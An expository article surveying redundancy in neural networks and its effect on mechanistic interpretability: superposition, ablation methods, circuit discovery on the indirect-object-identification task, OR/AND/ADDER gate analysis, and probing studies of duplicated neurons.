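# Redundant features in neural networks, and whether further training can make learned knowledge easier to interpret

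## Redundancy, localisation and the terms used to study them

Redundancy in a neural network means that more than one part provides the same information or function, so the network can lose one of those parts with little effect on its performance. Localisation means identifying which parts carry a given concept, fact or behaviour. To show that a part carries something, researchers usually disable it and see what the network can no longer do. Redundancy can make this test misleading, because if another part provides the same thing, the network's performance changes little and researchers may wrongly conclude that the disabled part had no role.

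That raises the questions of how much redundancy trained networks contain, how it affects attempts at localisation, and whether further training can reduce it to give a network that is easier to interpret but still informative about the original. Most of the work on these questions belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that a person can follow. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

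### The parts of a language model

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes the results on. The intermediate numbers computed for a particular input are the network's activations. At some points, the network applies a simple non-linear function to each number in a list separately, for instance replacing negative values with zero. Each position in such a list is a neuron.

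The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which then passes through the layers as a running total. This running total is the residual stream. In each layer the model adds two things to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several parallel attention heads. At each position, a head gives weight to, or "attends" to, some of the earlier positions and copies part of the information there to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, where a higher logit means the token is more likely to come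 next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. This matters for redundancy because later layers receive only the sum of what earlier layers added. If two heads add the same vector, removing one still leaves the other's contribution in the sum.

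Researchers can intervene on neurons, attention heads or whole MLP layers, and "component" covers all of these.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Given the word "dog", a model may represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Networks usually represent a feature as a direction in their activations. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is roughly x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. The best-known example is word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

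Some neurons represent a single feature, such as the neurons in image models that respond to curves, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons in those models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one explanation, which is that a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. They call this superposition.

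Their experiment used very small networks and artificial data. Each input was a list x of feature values. The network had to compress the list into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then rebuild it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features that were always active (nonzero) and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. With five equally important features, each active only 5% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as the corners of a regular pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. The interference does little harm when features are rare, since they seldom occur together and the ReLU filters out some of the noise. Without the ReLU, the benefit of superposition never outweighs the interference.

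The amount of room each feature got also depended on its frequency. When the experimenters made one of the five more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, until at some point the network stopped representing it. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Although neurons are scarce on this account, trained networks do hold spare copies of some information. *Shannon observables* (2025), a work on measuring how groups of variables share information, reports that as a classifier of handwritten digits trained, the correct label could be read from any one of a growing number of neurons.

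The two findings are compatible. In superposition, room for separate directions is scarce, but a single direction can still have weight on many neurons, and the feature can then be read from each of them alone. A network may therefore pack thousands of rare features together while representing one it needs on every input, such as the digit's label, in dozens of neurons. This link between a feature's frequency and its redundancy is an inference, because in the toy models each feature has exactly one direction and the training objective doesn't reward a second.

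Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now work with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to express a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features.

### Circuits and ablations

Few behaviours depend on one component alone. To study how components work together, researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are connections from one component's output to another's input. Since every component adds to the same stream, each head can take input from every component in earlier layers, so the number of edges grows quickly. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 80,581 edges in Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 24 layers of 16 heads each.

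A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. The simplest well-known example has two heads and continues repeated text. If a passage contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "D" again, the model should predict "urs". A previous-token head has already recorded at "urs" that the preceding token was "D". An induction head at the second "D" searches for that record, finds it at "urs" and raises the logit for "urs".

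The standard way to test such claims is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with something else and seeing what changes. Three replacements are common.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally do not consider this principled unless zero is the unit's normal resting value.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over some set of texts. This removes whatever varies between the texts and keeps whatever is constant. The average can still be a value that never occurs: if two neurons' joint activations lie on a circle, their mean is the empty centre.
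- An interchange intervention takes the activation from a run on a different input. To find what carries grammatical number, one might run "The manager" but insert one head's activation from "The managers", then check whether the model moves from "is" towards "are".

An interchange can run in either direction. Putting the altered value into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting the normal value into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the choice of replacement can change which circuit a search recovers for the same model and task.

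### The running example: indirect object identification

Researchers looking for circuits have most often used a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched for the circuit that performs this task in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They generated sentences from 15 templates and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

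A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and saying the remaining one. The circuit follows roughly this procedure, using 26 of the model's 144 heads in seven roles.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record "John" at the token after its first mention |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
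| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

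Some of these labels fit better than others. Wang and colleagues call one duplicate-token head and two induction heads "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are blurred. The circuit also covers only attention heads, with the MLP layers left in place throughout. Even so, the table shows redundancy before any heads are removed. Every role has more than one head, and the duplicate-token and induction heads produce the same signal in different ways.

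Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because zero ablation gave noisy results and later components may rely on a head's average output. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names. One name always repeats in ordinary IOI sentences, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which the circuit has to detect.

They judged the circuit partly by its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. They measured this as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's. A smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. The gap was 0.46, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

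Faithfulness does not detect redundancy, as they show with an invented example. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and succeeds if either one does. C₁ alone is then perfectly faithful, even though it leaves out C₂. A circuit is complete if it includes every part that can produce the behaviour, so that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. Formally, for every subset K of a circuit C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where F measures performance and M is the model. This means the circuit without K should perform about as well as the model without K. If C₁ is the proposed circuit and K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still succeeds through C₂, so C₁ fails the test. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so in practice researchers can only sample them.

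A third criterion, minimality, guards against the opposite mistake of including parts that the behaviour does not need.

### Four things called redundancy

The word covers at least four situations, and they have different consequences for localisation.

The strictest form of redundancy is near-identical copies. The motor control paper *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) defines redundancy as duplication by interchangeable elements that all do the same thing. Artificial networks contain something close to this. In 2022, Doimo and colleagues found that wide networks form groups of neurons whose activations differ only by small perturbations. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites their result as a possible reason why oversized networks can fit noisy data and still do well on new data.

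In a looser sense, a part is redundant if the network does as well without it. Mueller cites pruning, which deletes weights, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, as evidence that much of a network is removable in this sense. But a removable part may not duplicate another part, because it may do nothing, or the test may not require what it does. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant modules. They think it more likely that parts look redundant when one examines only a small part of what the model learned to do, such as its handling of sentences from 15 templates.

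Some parts are backups, which matter only once another part is gone. The standard example is the backup name movers. Mueller uses the philosophical term preemption for such cases, in which the active cause also cancels the backup's effect. Ablating a backup by itself changes little, so researchers tend to find it only after removing the part it replaces.

Finally, a model may contain several different subnetworks that can each do the whole job. Biologists call the general phenomenon degeneracy. *Notes on Degeneracy and Robustness* (Dey and Marchetti, 2025) defines it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, and contrasts it with redundancy, which it takes to imply identical backups. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have such alternative subnetworks in normal operation, without any ablation to activate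 them. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that circuits with different edges can still carry out the same computation, in which case counting subnetworks overstates the number of mechanisms.

Distinguishing the four matters in practice. Merging near-identical neurons should do little harm. Deleting a backup may also seem harmless, but it leaves the network more fragile. Someone who picks one of several working subnetworks as the explanation has no guarantee that the others would behave the same way on unfamiliar inputs.

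### What "more interpretable" could mean

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. This is a demanding standard, and claims that training has made a network more interpretable often rest on something easier to measure.

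Learned knowledge can become easier to interpret in several senses. A behaviour may depend on fewer parts, such as a few dozen edges instead of hundreds. Each part may stand for a single concept. A concept may also gain a stable location, so that researchers can look for it in the same place every time and remove it there without leaving a copy elsewhere. Finally, people who study the network may be able to explain or predict it better than before.

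Success on one of these measures does not imply success on the others. If Elhage and colleagues are right about superposition, fitting a model into fewer neurons may force more features to share each neuron. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish researchers who start from a part of the model and ask what it does from those who start from a concept and ask which parts carry it. Having one concept per part mainly helps the first group, while keeping each concept in a stable location mainly helps the second. Only tests with people can show whether either improves human understanding.

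Further training creates a difficulty because it changes the network being studied. The retrained network may produce the same outputs through a different computation, and its cleaner circuit would then explain only the new network.

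## Why training leaves spare copies, and why removing one part can miss them

No term in the training loss rewards duplication, so if trained networks hold spare copies, something must favour them indirectly. The usual candidates are noise, weight decay, dropout and the freedom to change weights without changing what the network computes. A few lines of algebra are enough to check each one, and weight decay is a weaker cause than people often claim.

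### Averaging out noise

Suppose a neuron carries a feature of strength f plus noise with standard deviation σ. In a trained network, much of this noise is interference from other features. If k neurons carry the same feature, a later layer can average them, which leaves the signal at f. If the noise in each neuron is independent, the variance of the average is k(σ/k)² = σ²/k, so its standard deviation is σ/√k. Averaging four copies therefore halves the noise, and halving it again takes sixteen copies in total.

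Averaging copies reduces noise less when their noise is correlated. If the noise in any two of k copies has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which never falls below ρσ² however many copies there are. At ρ = 0.5, four copies cut the standard deviation by only about a fifth. Two neurons with the same incoming weights receive the same interference, so for them ρ = 1 and averaging gains nothing. Averaging out noise is therefore a reason for a network to have several neurons that share one feature but differ in what else they respond to. It does not explain the near-identical neurons that Doimo and colleagues found in wide networks.

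Copies also take up room that other features could use, which suggests that redundancy helps only up to a point. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* argues that generalisation is best at an intermediate level of redundancy, and reports this pattern in masked autoencoders, networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. The evidence is thin because the experiments mainly illustrate the theory. The paper also counts any statistical dependence between variables as redundancy, but two dependent neurons can't necessarily replace each other.

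### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. This may favour copies, because splitting one large weight into several smaller ones reduces the penalty.

When k existing neurons always have the same activation a, a later unit can receive the input w·a from one of them or from all k. Weight decay penalizes squared weights. Using one neuron gives a penalty of w², while using all k, with a weight of w/k on each, gives k(w/k)² = w²/k. With w = 2 and four neurons, the penalty falls from 4 to 1. Equal weights minimize the penalty, so once copies exist, weight decay spreads the connection evenly over them. Removing one neuron then removes only 1/k of the input.

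This leaves out the penalty on the copies' own incoming weights. For a ReLU neuron, let u be the length of its incoming weight vector and w its outgoing weight. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by a positive number c multiplies the neuron's output by c, and dividing the outgoing weight by c cancels the change. Only the product s = uw affects what the network computes. For a given s, the penalty u² + w² is smallest when u = w = √s, where it equals 2s. If s is split equally among k copies, each copy has a product of s/k and a penalty of at least 2s/k, so the smallest total penalty is again 2s.

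With s = 4, for example, a single neuron with u = w = 2 has a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. Four neurons with u = w = 1 have a penalty of 2 each, for the same total of 8. The total also stays the same if the neurons have unequal shares of s.

Weight decay therefore neither encourages nor discourages copies of a ReLU neuron. It favours sharing only where the incoming weights are already needed, for instance because the network also uses each neuron for something else. The penalty is exactly equal with and without copies only for ReLU-like functions. GPT-2 and many other language models use smooth functions that don't rescale exactly, so for them the calculation is a rough guide.

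### Dropout

Dropout is a training method that sets each neuron's activation to zero at random, with probability p, and divides the surviving activations by 1 − p to keep the average unchanged. Suppose k identical neurons each contribute s/k to a later unit. The total still averages s, but it now varies from step to step, with variance

s²p / ((1 − p)k).

If the network is minimising squared error on that unit, the expected loss rises by exactly this amount. With s = 1 and p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.33 for one neuron and 0.17 for four.

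Dropout silences neurons independently, even identical ones, so exact copies get the full √k benefit that they couldn't get against interference. Rescaling a neuron's weights doesn't reduce the variance from dropout, because the variance depends on the neuron's contribution (its activation times its outgoing weight), which stays the same when the incoming weights grow and the outgoing weight shrinks. So dropout, unlike weight decay, favors copies if the gain outweighs the loss of room for other features. It can only explain copies in networks that were trained with it.

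### Unused freedom in the weights

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that many different weight settings can implement the same function. They call this degeneracy, though biologists use the word differently. For example, an attention head has one matrix that reads information and another that writes it out, and only their product affects the output.

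Degeneracy can be measured by an effective parameter count. In simple cases this is the number of weights minus the number of independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. If a model has three weights and its loss is w₁², then w₂ and w₃ are free and the count is 1. The general definition uses V(ε), the volume of weight settings with a loss below ε. The count is twice the exponent with which V(ε) scales as ε shrinks. In the example, a loss below ε requires |w₁| < √ε, so V(ε) scales as ε to the power ½ and the count is again 1. The two methods differ for a loss such as w₁²w₂². Starting from zero, either weight can move alone without changing the loss, so subtracting both directions would give a count of 0. But moving both weights together does change the loss, and the general definition gives 1.

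Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, predicts that training is biased towards settings with a low count, because they lie in broader regions of low loss. Strictly, the prediction applies to the best possible solution with unlimited data. Bushnaq and colleagues adapt it to ordinary networks by measuring how far the outputs move from the trained network's outputs and ignoring differences smaller than some ε. They describe the choice of ε as an open problem.

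Identical neurons are a simple source of this freedom. If two neurons always have the same activation f, a unit in the next layer receives (w₁ + w₂)f, so one weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount without changing the result. This gives one free direction for every unit in the next layer. For a given sum, the weight decay penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, so weight decay leads to the equal sharing derived above.

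The same freedom arises when a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of several others' activations, even if it copies none of them. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two more sources of this freedom. Some combinations of changes to a layer's inputs may have no effect on the network's output. If several ReLU neurons switch on and off for the same inputs, their weights can also be mixed without changing the result. Attention heads with matching attention patterns allow similar mixing. For two heads of the size used in GPT-2 small, with 64 dimensions each, this gives 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions.

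A bias towards degeneracy is a reason to expect spare capacity in trained networks, but a weaker reason to expect the network to fill it with duplicates. A ReLU neuron that never fires leaves even more freedom than a copy that is in use. All the silent neuron's outgoing weights are free, and so are small changes to its incoming weights, while a copy in use mostly frees only the outgoing ones.

The account also suggests a way to simplify a network without retraining it. If two neurons have identical activations on the training data, one can add the second neuron's outgoing weights to the first's and set the second's to zero. The next layer's activations stay exactly the same on that data, and the second neuron no longer affects them. Bushnaq and colleagues show that in fully connected ReLU networks, each such freedom in the weights allows at least one interaction between parts to be removed.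 They conjecture that the resulting network will be easier to interpret. Studying it should also reveal a good deal about the original, since both compute the same thing on the training data, though they can differ on unfamiliar inputs where the two neurons' activations differ. Exact duplicates are rare in practice, so real applications would have to use approximate ones.

Some parts of a network are spare only on certain inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a way to search the weights for directions that can be ablated on some inputs but not on others.

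### Three ways of combining two senders

Whether an ablation misses a redundant copy depends on how the component receiving the copies' outputs combines what these senders provide. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three possibilities, called gates. In an AND gate, the receiver responds only if all its senders are active. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the receiver's response is the sum of the senders' contributions.

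They built each gate in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, that output constants. Each head outputs 1, except that A₂ outputs 1.5 for ADDER. The receiver takes the sum of these outputs, x, and computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR, ReLU(x − 1) for AND, and ReLU(x) for ADDER. Ablating a head sets its output to zero.

| A₁ | A₂ | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
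| ablated | active | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| active | ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ablated | ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The OR column is the truth table for two redundant senders. The same two heads produce the AND column, so their redundancy depends on the receiver. An OR gate needs a receiver that saturates, which means that beyond a certain point more input makes no difference. Attention can saturate because a head's attention weights add up to one. Once nearly all the weight is on one token, further evidence for that token changes little.

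If the receiver adds up copies that arise from noise averaging or dropout, they form an ADDER rather than an OR gate, and removing one of k equal copies lowers the total by 1/k. This drop is easy to detect with two copies, but with fifty it is only 2%, and a test that ignores small effects would miss every copy.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Chen and colleagues call the two directions of an interchange intervention noising and denoising. Noising puts an activation from a corrupted text into a clean run, and denoising puts an activation from a clean text into a corrupted run. In the IOI task, the corrupted text might have "Alice" in place of the second "John".

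For an OR gate, noising starts in the top row of the table, where both senders are active and the output is 1. Corrupting either A₁ or A₂ leaves the other active, so the output is still 1. Both senders therefore look irrelevant when tested one at a time, although corrupting both at once would change the output to 0.

Denoising starts in the bottom row, where the output is 0. Restoring either A₁ or A₂ alone raises it to 1, so denoising reveals each sender's full effect.

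An AND gate gives the opposite result. Corrupting either sender in a clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both. Restoring one sender in a corrupted run leaves the other corrupted and the output at 0, so denoising finds neither. With an ADDER gate, corrupting or restoring either sender changes the output, so both methods find both senders.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different way. Its example is a model in which two nodes, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output. {A} and {B} are the same size and nothing else separates them, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. If A is set to 1 while X is 0, which amounts to denoising A, the model outputs 1 but the circuit {B} outputs 0, which rules out {B}. The corresponding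 test on B rules out {A}, leaving {A, B}.

The methods that search for circuits automatically mostly use noising. How they fail on an OR gate depends on how they search.

- ACDC (automated circuit discovery) works backwards from the output and permanently removes any edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. It removes the first sender it tests. The second then becomes essential and stays, so the order of testing decides which one survives.
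- EAP (edge attribution patching) estimates every edge's effect from gradients while all other edges remain intact. With both senders active, the OR receiver has saturated and its gradient is zero, so EAP finds neither.
- EdgePruning learns a mask over all edges at once, with pressure to keep few of them. It keeps one sender, and the mask's starting values decide which.

All three behaved this way in the toy transformer.

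### Why small circuits lose redundancy

Removing one sender from an AND or ADDER gate changes the output, so a faithful circuit needs all the edges of these gates. An OR gate works equally well with one sender. The smallest circuit that achieves the best faithfulness therefore has every AND edge, every ADDER edge and exactly one edge from each OR gate.

Completeness means that removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, so the requirements for AND and OR gates swap. The circuit must include every OR edge, because any sender left behind would keep the receiver active. One edge from each AND gate is enough, since the gate fails without it. All ADDER edges are still necessary.

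So a search that rewards both faithfulness and small size discards duplicates by design, and better optimisation worsens the problem by removing more of them. Researchers usually search this way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure as ranking the edges and keeping the smallest set of top-ranked ones that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%.

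The choice among OR senders is also arbitrary. Choosing one sender from each of ten two-sender OR gates gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible circuits of the same size and faithfulness. These circuits share all their AND and ADDER edges, whereas a theorem in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* concerns circuits that barely overlap.

Faithfulness scores are also less reliable than this reasoning assumes. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared equally large circuits that four search methods had found on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. They argue that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so a circuit can score well because it suits those altered inputs. Restoring selected signals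 from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 such cases they had chosen. But some of the disagreement may arise simply because the score compares whole probability distributions, while the check on behaviour uses only the final answers.

### Finding OR gates in a real model

Chen and colleagues propose running each search with both noising and denoising and comparing the results. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. *CLUE* (2025), on making models forget chosen knowledge, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), on locating mechanisms during post-training, use the same scheme.

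In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the effects of removing edges roughly matched their labels. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges into the same receiver did much more damage than removing one, while removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. The OR gates also fit the known circuit, since nearly all of them joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates tended to join heads with different roles, and the three name movers fed the final output through an ADDER.

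Using both directions made the circuits more complete than noising alone at the same size, and about as faithful. It also made them more consistent. Across 30 random seeds, EdgePruning circuits of 1,000 edges for IOI differed from one another by about 90 more edges on average when the search used noising alone. The increase was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP. The small increase for EAP fits the theory, since a method that misses both senders doesn't arbitrarily include one of them.

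It is much less clear how common OR gates are. With ACDC, Chen and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, which would make about a third of the edges redundant in this sense. With EAP and EdgePruning, OR edges were significantly rarer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to each OR edge contributing little to the output, so that methods that select edges by their individual effect rank it low. The labels also depend on circuit size. If the denoising circuit is much larger than the noising circuit, many ADDER edges end up labelled as OR, so the researchers kept the two circuits about equal in size. But two sets of equal size always have the same number of unshared members, so some of the balance between AND and OR edges may come from that choice. The one-third figure is best read as a property of ACDC on a small model, not as a measurement of redundancy in language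 models generally.

The alternative is to ablate parts in combination. Chen and colleagues reject this because it would take too much computation, and the number of combinations supports their view. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. The edges of Pythia-1.4b form more than 3 billion pairs. An OR gate with five senders would require removing all five together. Denoising needs only one extra test per edge, so it avoids testing combinations.

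Chen and colleagues state that this saving assumes the receiver connects directly to the output. Suppose instead that the output is (A₁ OR A₂) AND A₃. Corrupting A₁ in a clean run changes nothing, because A₂ still satisfies the OR. Restoring A₁ in a corrupted run also changes nothing, because A₃ is still corrupted. Single tests in both directions therefore miss A₁ and, by the same reasoning, A₂.

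Denoising also misses backups that are inactive in normal operation, because restoring their normal, inactive state in a corrupted run has no effect.

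## Measuring duplicated information in neurons and in learned features

Researchers can also look for duplicates in a network's activations, without guessing which parts to remove together. They record the activations on many inputs and measure how much of a layer's information is available from only some of its neurons. They can do this by predicting the remaining neurons' activations from the chosen ones, or by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from activations. If a probe does as well on a tenth of the neurons as on all of them, the other nine tenths add nothing to that prediction.

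Such studies often report that 80% or 90% of a network is redundant. These percentages depend heavily on each study's definition of a duplicate and its limit on accuracy loss.

### Spare units in wide image networks

A wider network has more room to memorise chance patterns in its training data, yet its accuracy on new data usually doesn't fall. In an early study of this puzzle, *Frivolous Units* (2019), Casper, Boix and colleagues asked what the extra units do. A unit is a neuron or, in an image network, a filter applied across the whole image. They trained several architectures at a quarter, half, one, two and four times the standard width and counted two kinds of unit.

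Prunable units are ones the network can lose without much change in its output. Casper and colleagues estimated their number by ablating random sets of units until 20% of the predicted labels changed. They used "redundant" more narrowly, for units whose activations are linear combinations of other units' activations. They counted these with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. If 100 directions account for 95% of the variance in a layer of 500 units, 400 units count as redundant.

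In nearly every experiment, doubling the width more than doubled the numbers of prunable and redundant units. The exceptions were redundant units in the Inception-v3 networks and prunable units in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels. The number of units that were neither prunable nor redundant also grew, but more slowly.

Duplicated information and prunability can occur separately. Suppose a layer has activation u and feeds the output through a weight θ. Two copies of the layer with weights θ/2 + b and θ/2 − b together still produce θu, for any b. With θ = 2 and b = 10, the weights are 11 and −9. The copies carry identical information, but removing the second changes the output from 2u to 11u, and removing the first changes it to −9u. Weight decay would discourage this extreme case, since the squared weights add up to 202, compared with 2 for equal weights. Conversely, a unit that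 resembles no other can be pruned if its outgoing weights are zero.

In AlexNet image classifiers that differed only in the variance of their initial weights, one setting mostly gave the wider networks more prunable units, while another gave them more correlated ones. Casper and colleagues also tested whether width affected how interpretable single units were, by generating the image that most strongly activated each unit and using its smoothness as a proxy. Thin and wide networks differed, but neither was consistently better. Smoothness is a crude proxy for human understanding, but the result does not support the idea that networks with fewer spare units have more interpretable ones.

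Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They kept a random group of neurons, set the rest of the layer to zero and measured the error without retraining, repeating this for 500 random groups of each size. Above a certain size, a group of w neurons did about as well as a separate network whose entire last layer had w neurons, and the gap to the best achievable error shrank in proportion to 1/√w, the rate at which averaging reduces independent noise.

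They call a group above this size a clone. A clone needed about 50 of the layer's 512 neurons to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100 (the same with 100 classes). These layers therefore held roughly ten, five and five copies of the information the task required. A linear map from one clone could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly, and the small errors were nearly uncorrelated. Each copy is a whole group of neurons, and a neuron in one group need not have a matching neuron in another.

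Clones appeared only in networks that were wide throughout and were trained with weight decay until they made no errors on their training data. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the training error reached zero at about epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Over the next 20 epochs, the training error of random groups of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero. The same network trained without weight decay had no clones. This is unexpected if weight decay neither favors nor penalizes copies, as is the case for exact copies of a ReLU neuron. Perhaps weight decay shrinks the parts of each neuron's weights that don't help fit the data, so that what the neurons have in common stands out, but this is conjecture.

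Clones were also absent from ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Even a network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of those neurons weren't enough to reconstruct the rest. Language models can't reach zero training error either, because the next word of ordinary text isn't always predictable. If the conditions found by Doimo and colleagues hold generally, we shouldn't expect language models to contain clones of this kind.

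### Reading a task from part of the network

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, studied two early language models, BERT and XLNet. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the vector that a layer outputs. BERT has 768 neurons per layer and 9,984 in total, counting the embeddings as a layer. They recorded every neuron's value on about 44,000 tokens, grouped correlated neurons and kept one random member of each group. Then they trained new probes for 11 language tasks on the remaining neurons. They could discard 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet with no loss in average accuracy.

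Most of the discarded coordinates were probably not near-copies of the ones that were kept. Dalvi and colleagues measured the distance between two coordinates as 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation, and obtained the 85% figure with a distance threshold of 0.7. Coordinates could therefore be grouped together with an average correlation of only about 0.3, at which one accounts for about 9% of the variance in the other. The probes still worked because the remaining coordinates together held the information the tasks needed.

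With a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the groups had all their members in a single layer or in adjacent layers. Adjacent layers are similar partly because a coordinate in the residual stream tends to keep much of its value from one layer to the next.

Redundancy also varied with the task. For tasks such as labelling parts of speech, up to 11 of BERT's 13 layers individually came within 1% of a probe that used all the layers. For textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), no single layer did. Dalvi and colleagues also selected neurons for each task separately, and for several tasks fewer than 100 neurons kept more than 97% of the accuracy. But they count both duplicate neurons and neurons irrelevant to the task as redundant, so this result does not measure duplication alone.

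Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that careful selection of neurons was often unnecessary. They studied 30 image models, mostly using the layer just before the output. They trained probes on random subsets of this layer's neurons, using image tasks that the models had not been trained for. Their measure of redundancy is 1 − f/n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number that reaches 90% of the full layer's accuracy on average. The table gives this measure as the percentage of neurons that one can discard, for models trained on ImageNet.

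| Model | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

How redundant a model looks can depend heavily on the task. About 205 randomly chosen neurons from a layer of ResNet50 are enough for CIFAR-10, but Flowers needs about 1,640. Flowers and CIFAR-100 have about 100 classes each, compared with 10 for CIFAR-10 and 37 for Pets, so tasks with finer distinctions seem to need more of the layer.

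ResNet50 on ImageNet is also where Doimo and colleagues found no clones. The two results are compatible because the clone test is stricter. A clone must reproduce the whole layer and make almost no errors on the original 1,000-class task, while Nanda and colleagues require 90% of the accuracy on a simpler task. A layer may encode broad distinctions many times but fine ones only once.

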